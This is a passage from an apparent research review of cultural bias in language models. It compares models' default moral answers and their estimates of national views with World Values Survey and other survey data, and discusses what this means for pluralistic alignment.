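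Scores also depend on how confident the model is. If a model always picks the same option, its similarity to a country depends only on the share of people there who chose that option. For example, one question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Of the three countries, the United States gets the highest similarity score, but four in ten Americans gave an answer that the model almost never gives.

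### The first comparisons

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, which was trained mostly on English text. Most of the people who rated its answers during post-training were North Americans. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (*Which Humans?*, 2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each. They compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT's.

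They also calculated how well GPT's average answers correlated with each nation's, then compared the results with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The greater the distance, the worse the match (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). The match correlated even more strongly with income per person (0.85).

GPT was still an outlier when the researchers compared it with all the human populations together. Even the country whose answers are closest to a model's may therefore not be very similar to it. According to later researchers, Boelaert and colleagues hold a rival view, that models' response patterns don't match those of any group.

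*Which Humans?* also gave GPT two tests that did not ask for opinions. In one, GPT had to pick which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, GPT listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", and mostly gave personal traits rather than family or social roles. These results make it less likely that the Western slant comes only from developers training models to express approved opinions, since developers have little reason to care how a model answers questions like these.

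Later studies found similar patterns in more models. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and all five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Luther and Brown's results fit the same pattern.

### Western, rich or democratic

WEIRD combines five characteristics, and countries that have one of them often have the others. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate them. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 World Values Survey questions on social values and used the Wasserstein distance to compare its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. They chose an older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and tended to put nearly all the probability on one option. The default prompt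 told the model to answer as an average person in an unspecified country.

Each of the five characteristics was associated with a closer match when the researchers tested it alone. When they put all five into one regression, only wealth (standardised coefficient −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) still predicted the match. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance from the model. Qi and colleagues conclude that wealth matters most, but the reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about 0.3 on each coefficient, so it is uncertain which of the two matters more. The evidence is stronger that wealth predicts the match even between countries that are equally Western or non-Western.

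The most likely explanation is that people in rich countries write more of the training text, but the study only partly supports this. The number of internet users in a country did not correlate with how well the model matched that country, and the share of the population online did not explain the effect of wealth. A rating of internet freedom explained about a quarter of that effect. All three measures are crude proxies for how much of the training text comes from each country.

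When the prompt named each country, the model matched East Asian countries and Russia about as well as Western ones. Japanese, Chinese and Russian are far more common on the web than Arabic or Persian, so the amount of text in each language could explain these matches as well as wealth does.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, reached a different conclusion about wealth. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and ranked countries by their Jensen-Shannon similarity to each model. They then compared this ranking with rankings of how Western, rich or democratic the countries are, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also had three language models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

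| Model | Western | Rich | Democratic | Answers in conflict with human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

Here democracy is the best predictor for every model, and wealth is a weak one. The two studies used different questions, distance measures and statistics. Zhou and colleagues included questions about politics and institutions, where one would expect democracy to matter more, and they tested each characteristic separately. Neither study establishes which characteristic is responsible, but in both, models matched some non-Western societies better than a simple split between Western and non-Western societies would suggest.

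BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages, was the least WEIRD model. Qwen, a Chinese model, was also less WEIRD than the American models. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that Western models favoured values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured values such as harmony. The paper attributes this to both pretraining and human feedback. Comparing finished models can't separate the two, because Chinese and American developers differ in both.

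### Values, experience and human rights

Some of the similarity to WEIRD countries has little to do with moral concepts. One survey question asks how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives in the respondent's neighbourhood. GPT-3.5's answer was "not at all", which 77% of Singaporeans also chose. But a model has no neighbourhood, and a Kenyan who answers differently may have the same values as a Singaporean but live where the police or military interfere more. Questions about confidence in the police have the same problem. GPT-3.5's answer was "quite a lot", which 60% of Germans and 31% of Libyans chose.

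On other questions, the match with WEIRD countries reflects a norm that many developers would choose deliberately. GPT-3.5's answer was that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, a view shared by 91% of respondents in New Zealand and 23% in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues argue that closeness to WEIRD countries may sometimes be desirable, and that making models less WEIRD risks more answers that conflict with human rights.

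Their own figures only weakly support this argument. GPT-3.5 and Qwen differ considerably in how Western they are but have almost the same rate of conflict. Llama-3 is more Western than Qwen and had a higher rate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of all five models, 16.7%, when judged by the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Qwen's rate was 13.7%.

The gap between the best and worst models, 3.7 percentage points, is also smaller than the judges' error rate. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were also among the models tested, and their verdicts matched human ones in 91% of 150 cases. The people who checked the verdicts sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights.

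### Changing the language of the question

When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not move towards those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. They should have if the model had learned each population's values from text in its language. In Turkish, for instance, the model defended people's right to call publicly for violent protests, while 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements.

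Models' answers change with the language of the prompt. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports that models expressed similar values across varied prompts in one language but notably different values across languages. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages, and their answers varied considerably with the language.

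That questionnaire splits fairness into equality, the belief that everyone should have the same opportunities and resources, and proportionality, the belief that people should get what their efforts deserve. Its designers split the category partly because it was too simple to capture how beliefs about fairness differ between cultures. A study that used the older questionnaire can report that a model's answers emphasize fairness, but not which kind.

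In a more detailed comparison, *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini whether 13 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the original wording from the World Values Survey and a related European survey, in every language that interviewers had used in each country. The model answered each question ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

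The model's answers differed substantially between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues then measured the moral distance between each pair of countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two countries' average scores on question $i$. Suppose people in country A rate divorce 8 on average and people in country B rate it 3. If the model answers 7 in A's language and 6 in B's, the difference shrinks from 5 to 1. Distances between WEIRD and other countries often shrank, while distances within each group tended to grow slightly.

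The results varied by subject:

- **Cheating and bribery.** The model condemned these almost everywhere, more strongly than most populations do.
- **Divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex.** The model's answers in all languages clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. This accounts for most of the shrinking.
- **Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty.** The model was generally more accepting than people outside the WEIRD group.
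- **Political violence.** People nearly everywhere reject it, but the model's answers varied widely between languages and were often more accepting.

The paper contradicts itself about divorce and similar subjects. It describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries, but it also places the model's answers in the WEIRD range, where people accept these behaviours more. The shrinking distances better fit the reading that the model is more permissive.

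A language is also a poor substitute for a country. Interviewers used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan, so the model's answers for all three come from the same language. In Nigeria, 55% of the interviews were in English, so more than half of the model's "Nigerian" answer is the same as its British one. The method itself therefore removes some diversity, though this can't explain why answers in Hindi or Urdu would move towards WEIRD values.

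A chatbot may give different moral advice in Urdu than in English, but the Urdu advice won't necessarily be closer to what Urdu speakers think. The language of a prompt may affect how a model interprets the question, how well it processes the text, and which associations it draws on, and these effects don't have to reflect the values of the people who speak that language.

### Are the answers stable?

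All these comparisons assume that a model has fairly stable values that a survey can measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenged this assumption with tests on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues, who likewise found that small changes in wording could matter more than the differences in preference that researchers were trying to measure.

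The researchers also tested values indirectly, by having models choose between job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Some preferences were much more stable than others when a model was asked to explain its reasoning before rating the letters. Its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks changed a great deal (an effect size of 0.77), while its preference between letters that accepted or questioned hierarchy barely changed (0.015).

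Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and concluded that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues later compared 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

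Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and forcing it to choose could reveal a tendency that this neutral answer hides. But the forced preference might also be arbitrary, like a person's choice between two identical cups. To tell a hidden tendency from an arbitrary choice, researchers would need to test whether the same preference appears in other tasks, such as advising on how to divide aid.

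A better reply to the wider objection is that Khan and colleagues measured how far answers moved but didn't test whether the movement changed which countries were closest. A model's answers to individual questions could shift in different directions while their average over hundreds of questions stayed closest to Canada's. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* also found that values remained similar across prompts within one language, though it varied the content of prompts and used a different questionnaire. Khan and colleagues say their results don't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and look for changes in method that would overturn their own results.

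The broad finding that models' default answers are closer to those of rich, mostly Western countries than to those of poorer ones is the best supported. It holds for models from several companies, different measures of similarity, and questions in many languages. Random instability in the answers would not keep producing this pattern, but a shared bias in the method could, because most of the studies use multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. For example, if models tend to prefer moderate options, they will resemble countries where people do too. The tests of how GPT groups objects and describes an average person support the finding without relying on agreement scales.

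Narrower claims are less certain. A study with one prompt format can't reliably show whether a model's answers are closer to those of people in Canada or the Netherlands, or which position they favor on a single issue. The wide variation that Vicario and colleagues found on political violence could come from how each translation describes the violence. The models in all these studies are also several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

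### Default answers and clear encoding

Even a stable default answer would not show how clearly a model encodes the concepts behind it. Suppose a user asks whether a family should call off a wedding because the neighbours disapprove, and the model answers that the couple should decide for themselves. The model may have failed to detect the threat to izzat (family honour), or it may have detected the threat and still gave more weight to individual choice. An answer that supports the family would also be inconclusive, since the model might be agreeing with the user's framing.

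A model's default answer can hide what it has learned about other people's values. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it mostly chose "depends on the situation" and gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that probability rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians actually give that answer, so the model's picture of them was crude, but it clearly associated Russia with conservative views on sex.

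The model's explanation of its default answer also included the statement that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments. Under the survey method, this counts as a view, just as it would if a person answered that the morality of sex depends on the situation. Avoiding controversial questions can therefore make a model's views look closer to those of some countries than others.

Asking a model the same questions before and after post-training can show whether a default answer comes from pretraining. But base models are harder to survey because they continue text rather than answer questions, so part of any difference may come from how well each version follows the format.

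The evidence is mixed on how post-training affects models' cultural slant. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training from human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This suggests that the feedback did not create that model's Western slant, even though most of the people who gave it were North American. In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' comparison, post-training more than doubled how often models chose Japan as an example. Post-training can greatly change which culture a model talks about, but may have much less effect on whose opinions its answers resemble. The two studies used different models, so this difference may not hold generally.

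*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from an early base version of GPT-3, which had very little post-training. In 2021 the researchers had the model summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as an argument for controlling immigration. The summaries kept the original values of United Nations documents more often, perhaps because those documents' authors had negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

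These examples support the view that pretraining alone can produce an American slant. But they come from a qualitative study of selected texts, so they don't show how often such changes occurred. They also don't show that GPT-3 encoded Australian attitudes to guns unclearly. The model had the Australian text in its prompt, and may have represented the argument clearly but still summarized it in more common American phrases.

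To test whether default answers are related to how clearly a model represents a concept, researchers would have to measure both in a base model and in its post-trained version. If post-training changed the answers to questions about family reputation but left the representation of izzat the same, it would have changed only how the model uses that representation. If the representation changed too, the default answer might result from a weaker representation.

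## How accurately models estimate the moral views of named populations

A model whose default answers resemble those of Americans may still have learned what Pakistanis think. Researchers can test this by asking it to estimate how people in Pakistan would answer a moral question and comparing the estimate with survey results. Because the question is about other people's views, the model's own default matters less, and a model that avoids giving moral opinions has less reason to avoid answering. These estimates are therefore better evidence than default answers of how well a model encodes a population's views, although a poor estimate could still come from a failure to express what the model has learned.

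### Three kinds of error

Suppose a survey asks people in five countries how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, and three models estimate each country's average. All the figures are invented:

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Country B | 4 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Country C | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Country D | 6 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Country E | 8 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 5 |
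| Correlation with the survey | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Spread relative to the survey | | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Average error | | 1.28 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

Model 1 ranks the countries correctly, but its estimates for A and E are only 1.2 points apart, while the survey averages differ by 6. Model 2 exaggerates every difference, as a stereotype does. Model 3's estimates vary by the right amount but are matched to the wrong countries.

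Correlation can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. If $x_c$ is the survey average for country $c$ and $y_c$ is the model's estimate, the correlation across $n$ countries is

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})(y_c - \bar{y})}{n\, s_x s_y}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. Dividing by $s_y$ removes the size of the estimated differences, so a model can shrink them all by the same factor without changing the correlation. Researchers therefore also need the relative spread, $s_y / s_x$.

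The three kinds of error fit into one formula:

$$y_c = d + k\,(x_c - d) + e_c$$

Here $e_c$ is random error, $d$ is a default or average view, and $k$ is the share of each country's difference from $d$ that remains in the model's estimates. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, the estimates move towards $d$, and if $k$ is above 1, they exaggerate the differences. Model 1 has $k = 0.2$ and $d = 5$. If $d$ were 7, perhaps because the model's default was more permissive, its estimates would run from 6.0 for A to 7.2 for E. The correlation and spread would not change, but most countries would look far too accepting of divorce.

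Weak encoding predicts random error, a pull towards the average, or both. A model with only faint information about a country could report a noisy guess or fall back on what people in general think. Falling back is often sensible. If the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$ and the real differences between countries have variance $\sigma_x^2$, the estimates with the smallest squared error keep a share

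$$k = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

so a model whose noise is as large as the real differences should halve them. Weak encoding doesn't predict exaggeration, which requires a strong association between a country and a view. However, a pull towards the average doesn't prove weak encoding. Failed readout could also cause it, in the same way that OLMo-7B answered "shirt" for almost every country.

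### Early studies

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether models trained mostly on English text had learned moral differences between countries. After a prompt such as "In Pakistan getting a divorce is", they compared the probabilities of paired endings, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and averaged the log ratio over five pairs. They correlated these scores with World Values Survey averages for 19 topics in 55 countries and Pew averages for eight topics in 40 countries.

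When the prompts named a country, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew. When the prompts named no country, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with moral ratings by English speakers, though on less contested topics. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, but its scores and country rankings differed from Pew's, which suggests that it had not memorised the results.

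These correlations pool all topics and countries, so a model can score well just by learning that people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 further on World Values Survey answers from some countries and tested it on countries left out of that training. The correlation for the left-out countries rose from 0.23 to 0.76. Much of that gain probably came from learning what people condemn almost everywhere.

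The models estimated moral views more accurately for rich Western countries than for others. GPT-3 overestimated acceptance of abortion, euthanasia and casual sex outside the rich West, and underestimated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage within it. People in rich Western countries usually accept all of these more, so both errors understate a real difference. But GPT-3 also overestimated acceptance of wife-beating outside the rich West. More people in some of those countries do defend it, so this error looks like an exaggerated stereotype. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found another error that looks like one, in which a model greatly overestimated how many Russians condemn sex between unmarried adults.

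*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) extended the method to 20 models. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew, while Llama 2 70B's were −0.33 and −0.60. Llama's negative scores may come from the method, since a model of that size seems unlikely to have learned the reverse of most people's moral views. The researchers scored open models by the probabilities of words but asked GPT-4o directly for a number, which may explain part of GPT-4o's apparent advantage.

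The same group measured variation between countries in a second paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025). They tested five models with fewer than 800 million parameters, including two versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. For sex before marriage, it was 0.219 in the survey and at most 0.014 in the models. It is plausible that the models understate differences between countries, but the size of the gap means little because their scores come from log probabilities, which have no natural relation to the survey's scale. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave a moral questionnaire to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and also concluded that models understate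 moral differences.

In both papers, Mohammadi's group also recorded survey refusals and "don't know" answers as 0 on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable", then averaged them with the other answers. If a fifth of respondents refuse to answer a question about homosexuality and the rest average 4, the country's average falls to 3.2. Countries where people avoid the subject therefore look more disapproving than they are.

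### The 2026 study of moral stereotyping

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) used questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026). The questionnaire measured six values (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each question, and repeated every question ten times. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

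They measured the overall error for a country as the Euclidean distance between the model's estimates and the human averages on the six values:

$$D_c = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (y_{cf} - x_{cf})^2}$$

For example, a model that was half a point off on every value would have a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. GPT-4o also judged the overall moral concern of Western nations more accurately, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral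 Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations when questioned in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. For this test, the researchers asked 4,666 people in nine countries the same questions in those languages. The models also made large errors about non-Western populations on a 63-country questionnaire based on morality-as-cooperation, the rival to Moral Foundations Theory.

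The researchers call these errors stereotypes because they are predictable misjudgments of groups, but predictable errors don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Psychologists generally find that purity and duty matter more outside the West. Underestimating purity in Morocco and overestimating authority in Canada would therefore make the two countries look more alike, which corresponds to a pull towards an average in the formula.

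Some of the error in overall moral concern could also come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Canadians whatever the statement, a model that didn't account for this would seem to underestimate Nigerians' moral concern. But this can't explain why the models estimated some values less accurately than others in the same country.

### Results from newer models

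GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared. For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used ratings by 25,422 people in 90 societies of how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations each, such as arguing at a party. Four models estimated each society's average rating of all 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. These are norms about everyday behaviour, many of which few people would call moral, but the study separates the kinds of error especially well:

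| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Spread between societies, relative to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models were good at predicting which behaviours people in a society accept but poor at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour more. They also underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Within a society, however, they spread their ratings of different scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so a general tendency to choose moderate numbers doesn't explain the underestimate.

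The models understate how much societies differ overall, but simply widening the estimated differences would not help, because the estimates already vary more than their accuracy justifies. Squared error is lowest when the spread of the estimates, relative to the true spread, equals their correlation with the truth. For GPT-5, that would be about 0.27, but its actual relative spread was 0.49. When GPT-5 puts two societies one point apart, the real difference is therefore only about half a point on average, at least for a typical scenario.

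Models also misplace the differences between societies in mostly the same way each time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest correlation across societies, but its repeated answers had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Averaging more of its answers would therefore barely help.

Models were much more accurate for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, the correlation was higher for behaviours that respondents considered vulgar, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in these behaviours. A guidebook may warn tourists not to kiss in public but probably won't mention reading newspapers. If this is right, accuracy depends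 on how often text describes the differences between societies, which a count of a society's own writing would not measure.

Prompting the models in local languages for 16 societies raised correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and recovered 22% to 69% of the missing spread. This suggests that English prompts don't elicit everything the models have learned. But in a separate test with four societies and four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. None of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. They may have learned about Arab societies in general without learning how these two differ.

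### Are the errors larger because the encoding is weaker?

Models make larger errors when estimating the moral views of poorly documented populations, as expected if they encode those populations less clearly. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, report that models reflect Western societies more accurately and are especially inaccurate about the Middle East. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies after removing differences in overall rating level; development and error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77.

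But pulling every country toward the average by the same proportion can produce the same result. In the invented example, Model 1 keeps a fifth of every country's difference from the average. Its error is 0.8 points for country B, which is close to the average, and 2.4 points for country A, which is far from it. In the study of everyday norms, less developed societies also tended to be further from the average. When the researchers adjusted for this and for how widely each society's ratings varied between scenarios, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did. That adjustment may remove too much, because variation in ratings is closely related to development.

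A better test is how much of a society's distinctiveness a model recovers. For each society, Eriksson and colleagues calculated how far the model's estimates moved when the society's real ratings departed from the average for a scenario. A value of 1 would mean full recovery:

| Region | Recovery, range across the four models |
|---|---|
| West, including all of Europe | 0.18–0.29 |
| Latin America | 0.17–0.28 |
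| Asia | 0.26–0.44 |
| Africa | 0.18–0.33 |

The models recovered at least as much of what was distinctive about African societies as about Western ones, and somewhat more for Asian societies. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models make larger errors about non-Western societies because they encode those societies more weakly. The evidence isn't decisive, because scenarios with large differences between societies, such as kissing, affect these figures most, and models do well on some of those. Researchers could repeat the calculation with the data on purity and authority from 48 countries to see whether moral values follow the same pattern.

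*The Culture Within* (2026) also found some evidence inside models. It measured the distances between 43 countries in the internal activity of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, and compared them with the distances between the countries' World Values Survey answers. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.52 at the layers the paper mainly studied, and over 0.5 at other layers in all three models. They remained positive after the researchers accounted for geography. The models therefore encode something about which countries have similar values, but this test doesn't show whether they encode particular moral views or represent some countries more clearly than others.

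### Other explanations

Some of the apparent error may come from the surveys. In the study of everyday norms, sampling noise explains little of the models' low scores, since even perfect estimates of the true averages would have had a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey. Respondents were mostly students, and no country's sample was nationally representative. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

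How accurate a model's estimates of moral values appear may depend on the survey used to check them. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) converted World Values Survey answers into scores for the moral foundations and compared them with scores from the newer moral foundations questionnaire in 15 countries. The two sets of scores agreed closely on sanctity, loyalty and authority, with rank correlations of at least 0.84, but the correlations for the other foundations were weak or negative. The conversion may be at fault, since the World Values Survey was not designed to measure the foundations. Even so, a model's estimate of how much a country values fairness could look accurate against one survey and wrong against the other. Measured errors on sanctity are easier to trust because the two surveys agree there.

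National averages also hide disagreement within countries. A model trained mostly on English-language newspapers from Lahore might describe their readers' views well but misjudge the Pakistani average. The 2026 study of moral stereotyping used an online questionnaire, so its respondents may have been more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. If their views were also closer to Western ones, the models' errors about the whole population could be larger than the study found.

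A model's accuracy for a country may also depend on what the prompt contains. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested predictions for 125 countries and found that accuracy depended almost entirely on one number supplied in the prompt. An accurate prediction in such a test is weak evidence of what the model has learned about the country. The paper also notes that larger errors for poorer, non-Western countries could come from misrepresentation or limited data, and that earlier research had not clearly separated the two.

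Text written by outsiders is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether their models' errors came from such text or from a lack of text about a country's morals. A model could learn a clear but distorted picture from outsiders, which would make its errors consistent rather than random. News reports might lead it to overestimate how many Pakistanis would excuse an honour killing, yet underestimate how much izzat (honour) affects whom a family visits or which job a daughter accepts. To test this, researchers would need survey questions about these ordinary decisions as well as about violence.

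## What uneven representation means for pluralistic alignment

A model that misrepresents what Pakistanis think is a problem for anyone who wants one assistant to serve people in both Lahore and Leeds. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to serve people with differing values rather than a single averaged set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it, and each requires something different from the moral concepts a model has learned.

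### Three forms of pluralism

Suppose a woman asks a model whether her sister, who wants a divorce, should wait until after a cousin's wedding, as their parents have requested. A divorce now could damage the family's izzat (honour) while the cousin's future in-laws are still forming an opinion of them.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model $M$ answers a question $x$ with every reasonable answer:

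$$M(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

Here the answers might include that the decision is the sister's alone, that a few months' wait would protect the cousin, and that everything depends on whether the sister is safe at home. To give the second answer, the model has to bring up the family's standing unprompted. If it encodes izzat poorly, it may leave that answer out or reduce it to a remark about gossip. The woman may not notice, because a list of two or three views looks complete.

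Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The second test depends on which population the developer has in mind. A view common in Lahore could fall below the threshold in a poll of all the model's users. But with a very low threshold, the model would present fringe views as equal to well-supported ones.

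*Steerable pluralism* means the model can answer from a perspective someone specifies. If the woman adds that her family cares deeply about izzat, the model still has to apply the concept, though it no longer has to introduce it. A model that had merged izzat with personal reputation might discuss only what people will say about the sister and overlook the cousin. One that had learned about izzat mainly from crime reports might warn her about violence that nothing in her message suggests.

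*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as some population $G$ does:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Under distributional pluralism, if 55% of people in Lahore would tell the sister to wait, the model should give that answer in about 55 of 100 attempts. This suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a woman who needs advice once. It is also the form of pluralism that a model could most easily achieve without representing the moral concept, since it could learn the percentage from a published poll. The model would then have little basis for answering questions that had never been polled. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the model would also repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity, and that a general assistant has no obvious target population.

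### Which sense of "fair"

A general instruction such as "be fair" does not let a developer avoid these choices. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people broadly agree that fairness is important but do not accept any single definition of it. *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) considers a robot that several people need at once. It could go to the most urgent case, the person who has waited longest, or the most vulnerable person. Each rule is fair in some sense, so a robot that follows one of them without disclosing it has a value built into it.

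Some argue that a model will interpret "fair" in whichever sense was most common in its training text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that the cultural assumptions in such text become part of a model's learned representations. If so, an instruction that sounds neutral could spread an American idea of fairness, because most of the English in open corpora is American.

However, a prompt usually contains other information. Suppose a model has learned two senses of "fair", equal shares and shares that match each person's contribution. In a context $c$, the odds between them are

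$$\frac{P(\text{contribution} \mid c)}{P(\text{equal} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{contribution})}{P(\text{equal})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{contribution})}{P(c \mid \text{equal})}$$

If text uses "fair" to mean equal shares four times as often as shares based on contribution, the first ratio on the right is 1/4. If the context is a sales team dividing a bonus, and such a context is 20 times as likely with the contribution sense as with the equal-shares sense, the model should favour contribution by five to one. A strong clue from context can therefore easily outweigh a difference in frequency.

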